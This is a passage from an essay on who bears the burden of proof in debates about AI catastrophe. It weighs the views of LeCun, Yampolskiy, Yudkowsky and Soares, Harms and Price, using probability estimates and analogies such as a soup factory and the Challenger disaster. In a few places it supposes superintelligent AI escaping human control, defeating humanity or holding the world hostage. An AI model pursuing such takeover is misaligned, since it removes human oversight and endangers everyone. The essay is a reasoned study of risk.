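Optimists who promise a permanent guarantee of safety do need extraordinary evidence, but most safety claims are weaker than that. Airliners run on software that contains errors, and passengers are still reasonably safe because engineers design the aircraft so that one error does not bring it down. In the same paper's reconstruction, LeCun claims that the risks are overstated and manageable. He expects each new danger to prompt a defence, so that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages from other AIs much as filters block spam. There are reasons to doubt this, including Yampolskiy's view that people may not survive the first failure, but none is comparable to the enormous evidence for the conservation of energy that leads physicists to reject perpetual motion.

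Some writers go beyond the reversal and say that control is impossible. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) does so, and an article in Scientific American says "We now know there is no solution" to the control problem, citing a 2022 paper by Yampolskiy. A year before that paper, Yampolskiy had called the solvability of the problem one of the most important open questions in AI safety. Even if nobody can guarantee control, people might still keep it, just as most bridges stay up although nobody can guarantee that they will.

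In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019) that Yampolskiy quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticises a different assurance. He compares AI researchers who deny that their field will ever reach its long-term goals to a bus driver who admits he is driving towards a cliff as hard as he can, but promises that the bus will run out of petrol first. This is a good reply to people who are trying to build superintelligence while calling it impossible, but it doesn't apply to someone like LeCun, who expects human-level AI to arrive and to be controllable.

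Yudkowsky and Soares are best known for predicting catastrophe. According to *Book Review*, a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title means that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence in conditions like today's, with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer agrees but would add "probably". *The Problem*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a month before the book, says that smarter-than-human AI developed this decade will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe". Turning the slogan against people who expect AI to be safe is a claim about which side needs stronger evidence. Even if that claim were correct, it would not provide evidence for these predictions.

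Lack of precedent does not settle which side is making the extraordinary claim, since nobody has yet controlled a superhuman AI or failed to. Less expert people often direct more expert ones, as when shareholders direct engineers or patients choose among surgeons. But shareholders and patients rely on laws and professional reputations that an AI might not care about, so these cases are only a rough guide.

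Anyone can also make safety look improbable by dividing it into steps, as critics do with catastrophe. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gives an example in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone thinks 99% sounds reasonable for each year. The chance of surviving all hundred is then 37%. Harms presents this as bad reasoning, because nobody has any basis for choosing 99% for the year 2093, and people who had survived until then would presumably have learned a good deal about staying safe.

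Anyone confident that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it won't, needs strong evidence. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI experts, in which the median estimate of the chance of doom was 5%. A reader who starts at 5% needs new evidence that is 361 times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it is not to become 95% sure of catastrophe. To reduce the chance to one in 10,000, the reader needs evidence that is 526 times more probable if catastrophe is *not* coming. The two positions therefore require evidence of similar strength. The reader should count only evidence that the experts had not already considered, which makes both positions harder to reach.

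The reversal therefore shows that the slogan alone doesn't establish which claim is extraordinary, but it doesn't show that safety is. A critic who quotes the slogan against Yudkowsky assumes that catastrophe is improbable, and a believer in catastrophe who quotes it against LeCun assumes that control is improbable. Each has to defend that assumption before the slogan can support their case.

Someone could try to make the reversal specific enough to test. *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, a 2026 post, argues that people who were going to solve the problem deliberately would not behave as AI companies do now. The author says that companies promise safety measures for future models and drop the promises when they prove hard to keep, and cites Anthropic's removal of its commitments to pause development under certain conditions. This is evidence against a deliberate solution, since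 careful companies would be less likely to act this way. But it doesn't count against alignment turning out to be easy, in which case careless companies could succeed too.

### Doubting catastrophe without promising safety

Many critics do not claim that AI will be safe. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says that the "Scary Idea" of the organisation that later became MIRI goes far beyond the statement that advanced AI is a potential existential risk. He complains that he has not found a clear argument for it. He can hold this view without predicting that AI will be safe, so the reversed slogan does not apply to him.

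A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog is a clearer case. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he gives a 10% chance that superintelligence will never exist, 70% that ordinary training will be enough to align it, 70% that better methods will work if ordinary training fails, 60% that people will shut it down after a near miss, and 20% that it will be unable to defeat humanity. Catastrophe requires that none of these happen, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. He thinks the book's near-certainty is unjustified, but he also calls a 2.6% risk "totally fucking insane" and thinks the world should do much more about it. In his July 2026 guest post, *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, he again calls misalignment a serious risk.

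Truzzi's rule requires whoever makes a claim to support it, and this applies to the blogger's 2.6% estimate, so Harms asks for reasons. He points out that the blogger accuses the book of overconfidence while being over 97% confident himself that this kind of catastrophe will not happen. He also lists routes to disaster that the five stages omit, including a single rogue AI that takes the rest of the world hostage. Harms says the estimate is more optimistic than the average expert's, though the commenter who cited the survey replied that it is close to the median of 5%. Harms and the blogger are arguing about particular steps, which is more useful than arguing about who has the burden of proof.

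In the same 2026 exchange, Harms and a reader disagreed about what follows when a book does not prove its case. Harms wrote that it is "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it isn't conclusive, since that is a problem with the evidence. The reader answered that an idea without enough evidence sounds like a bad idea. Harms gave an imaginary case from before the invention of telescopes, in which a stranger makes a wild claim and defends it with a bad argument. A listener who thought the claim 1% likely should still think it about 1% likely. If asked why he does not believe it, he should answer that his prior is low. He should not give the lack of proof as a separate reason, because he has learned almost nothing from the bad argument.

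The reader replied that a book by the leading experts is different, because if they have collected the best arguments and these are unconvincing, that counts against their position. Harms agreed that missing evidence sometimes counts against a claim, but only if the claim would have left good evidence if it were true.

Both have a point. They disagree about how likely a true claim is to have a convincing book in its favour by now. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks the authors had a 60% chance of writing a convincing book if they were right and a 20% chance if they were wrong. If the book is unconvincing, the odds halve and the estimate falls to about 5%. But if a convincing book about an unbuilt machine is hard to write either way, with a chance of perhaps 10% if the authors were right and 5% if they were wrong, the estimate falls only to about 9.5%. Harms's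 view is closer to the second set of figures, which seems reasonable for the last steps of the argument. The early steps concern present systems, so people should expect good evidence for them if they are true.

A decade earlier, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2017) noticed critics treating lack of proof as disproof. Two of his colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, gave a seminar in 2016 criticizing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Häggström's own book on future technology. In Karl Popper's philosophy of science, one black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white, and the statement stands until somebody finds one. As Häggström describes it, his colleagues treated superintelligence like the black swan, so they felt entitled to assume that nobody can build a superintelligence until somebody does, and dismissed all the evidence that somebody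 might.

Häggström calls a person who argues like this a "vulgopopperian", and he thinks it is fair to give both hypotheses the same burden of proof. The label also fits some people who reverse the slogan. Someone who assumes that AI will be uncontrollable until its makers prove otherwise, and takes their failure to prove it as proof of doom, also exempts one hypothesis from that burden.

In practice, pessimists about AI may already carry more of the burden of proof. Truong and colleagues found that speakers on Fridman's podcast gave an average of 5.85 premises for pessimistic conclusions about AI and 5.47 for optimistic ones. The paper suggests that pessimists may have felt obliged to argue at greater length. The difference is small, though, and longer arguments are not necessarily better.

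### Asking developers to prove that AI is safe

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on developers. He writes that they, like the manufacturers of any other product, must show that their AI will be safe, whatever it can do or learn, whatever people use it for and however long it runs. This argument is stronger than the reversal because it does not depend on danger being probable. A drug company has to test a new drug even if almost all similar drugs have been harmless.

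The problem with Yampolskiy's rule is its standard of proof, which he admits is very high. He compares meeting it to proving that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone, a task "long known to be impractical", and thinks the most anyone can hope to show for an advanced AI is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". If so, no developer could ever meet the standard, and the rule amounts to a ban. Skeptics of AI catastrophe make the same mistake when they demand indisputable evidence. Drug regulators require trials, which can succeed or fail, and a workable rule for AI would also have to say which tests are enough. Yampolskiy also suggests a temporary moratorium on research into human-level AI, a more definite proposal that people can debate on its merits.

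Yampolskiy does not ask the people who warn of danger for the same degree of proof. Since complete proof is unlikely, he says, society should follow the precautionary principle and take measures against serious or irreversible harm even when the harm is unlikely and its cause unproved. He also quotes Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, as saying that by the time people have removed the uncertainty, "it could be too late". That is a fair reason for acting without proof, but the principle can also count against delaying superintelligence. Yampolskiy argues in the same survey that safe superintelligence might remove all the other threats to humanity's existence, so by his own account a moratorium might also do serious harm, and someone has to compare the harms on both sides.

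### Evidence for belief and evidence for precaution

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) centres his argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* on that comparison. (He is not Richard Price, Hume's eighteenth-century critic.) His rule is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to the harm AI does now. He saw no reason why people could not worry about both.

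Price bases his rule on how bad each possible mistake would be. An emergency department admits many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court errs in the other direction and lets some guilty people go, because punishing an innocent person is worse. Price concludes that when one mistake would be worse than the other, the burdens of proof should be unequal too.

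A 1% risk can justify a precaution without justifying the belief that the harm will occur. To take an example with invented figures, suppose one batch of soup in 10,000 from a factory contains dangerous bacteria. A sensor then shows that the cooker may have run too cool, a reading about 100 times more likely if the batch is contaminated than if it is not. The manager should now put the chance of contamination at about 1%. Selling a contaminated batch would do £20 million worth of harm. Each precaution in the table would prevent that harm, so it is worth taking if it costs less than £20 million multiplied by the chance of contamination.

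| What the manager might do | Cost | Chance of contamination needed | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a sample | £5,000 | 0.025% | 2.5 |
| Throw the batch away | £50,000 | 0.25% | 25 |
| Recall a year's stock, if nobody can trace the batch | £2 million | 10% | 1,100 |
| Believe that the batch is contaminated | – | over 50% | 10,000 |

With a likelihood ratio of about 100, the manager has enough evidence to throw the batch away but not nearly enough to recall a year's stock. If a reliable test is available, he should use it first, because testing and then discarding only a bad batch would cost £5,500 on average. He should believe throughout that the soup is probably fine. A colleague who says "You have no extraordinary evidence that this soup is dangerous" is right, but that doesn't change what the manager should do.

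Price's "low bar" therefore varies with the precaution, as with the cracked dam. He uses commercial aviation to suggest how safe AI ought to be. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has an accident, and he calls this a crude upper limit on the risk people might accept from AI that could wipe out the species. The estimate of 2.6% is 260,000 times higher. Even a critic who puts the risk at one in 10,000 is a thousand times over the limit. But nobody could show that any new technology is that safe, so requiring AI to meet the limit before going ahead would work like Yampolskiy's standard of proof. The limit also leaves out what people would lose by stopping. It is much easier to accept as a reason to investigate.

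Price's main historical example is the *Challenger* disaster, in which the claim that lacked evidence was the assurance of safety. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic shuttle failure, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about one in 100. The day before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that it was too cold to launch safely. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew. Price admits that the AI case differs, because those engineers had designed the part they were worried about and nobody has yet built the AI in question.

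A low bar can also be abused in the same way as the promises of infinite happiness that Laplace discussed, since anyone can describe a terrible enough disaster. If the harm in the soup example were £20 billion instead of £20 million, throwing the batch away would be worthwhile at a one in 400,000 chance of harm. Price recognises the problem and answers that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities researchers have given for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

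This is a reasonable answer, but someone still has to show that the probability is nearer 1% than one in a billion, and the experts' opinions deserve only as much weight as their reasons and track record support. Price is also asking us to trust experts on a question that he acknowledges they disagree about.

The opposite mistake is to treat reasons for taking a precaution as reasons to expect the disaster. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, says that some people in AI safety now accept the coming of superintelligence as "an article of faith". He traces this to a group that began by arguing that a very rare event can be worth preventing if it would be catastrophic enough. Whether or not he is right about the history, the inference would be a mistake, just as the manager's good reason to spend £5,000 testing the soup gives him no reason to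 expect bacteria.
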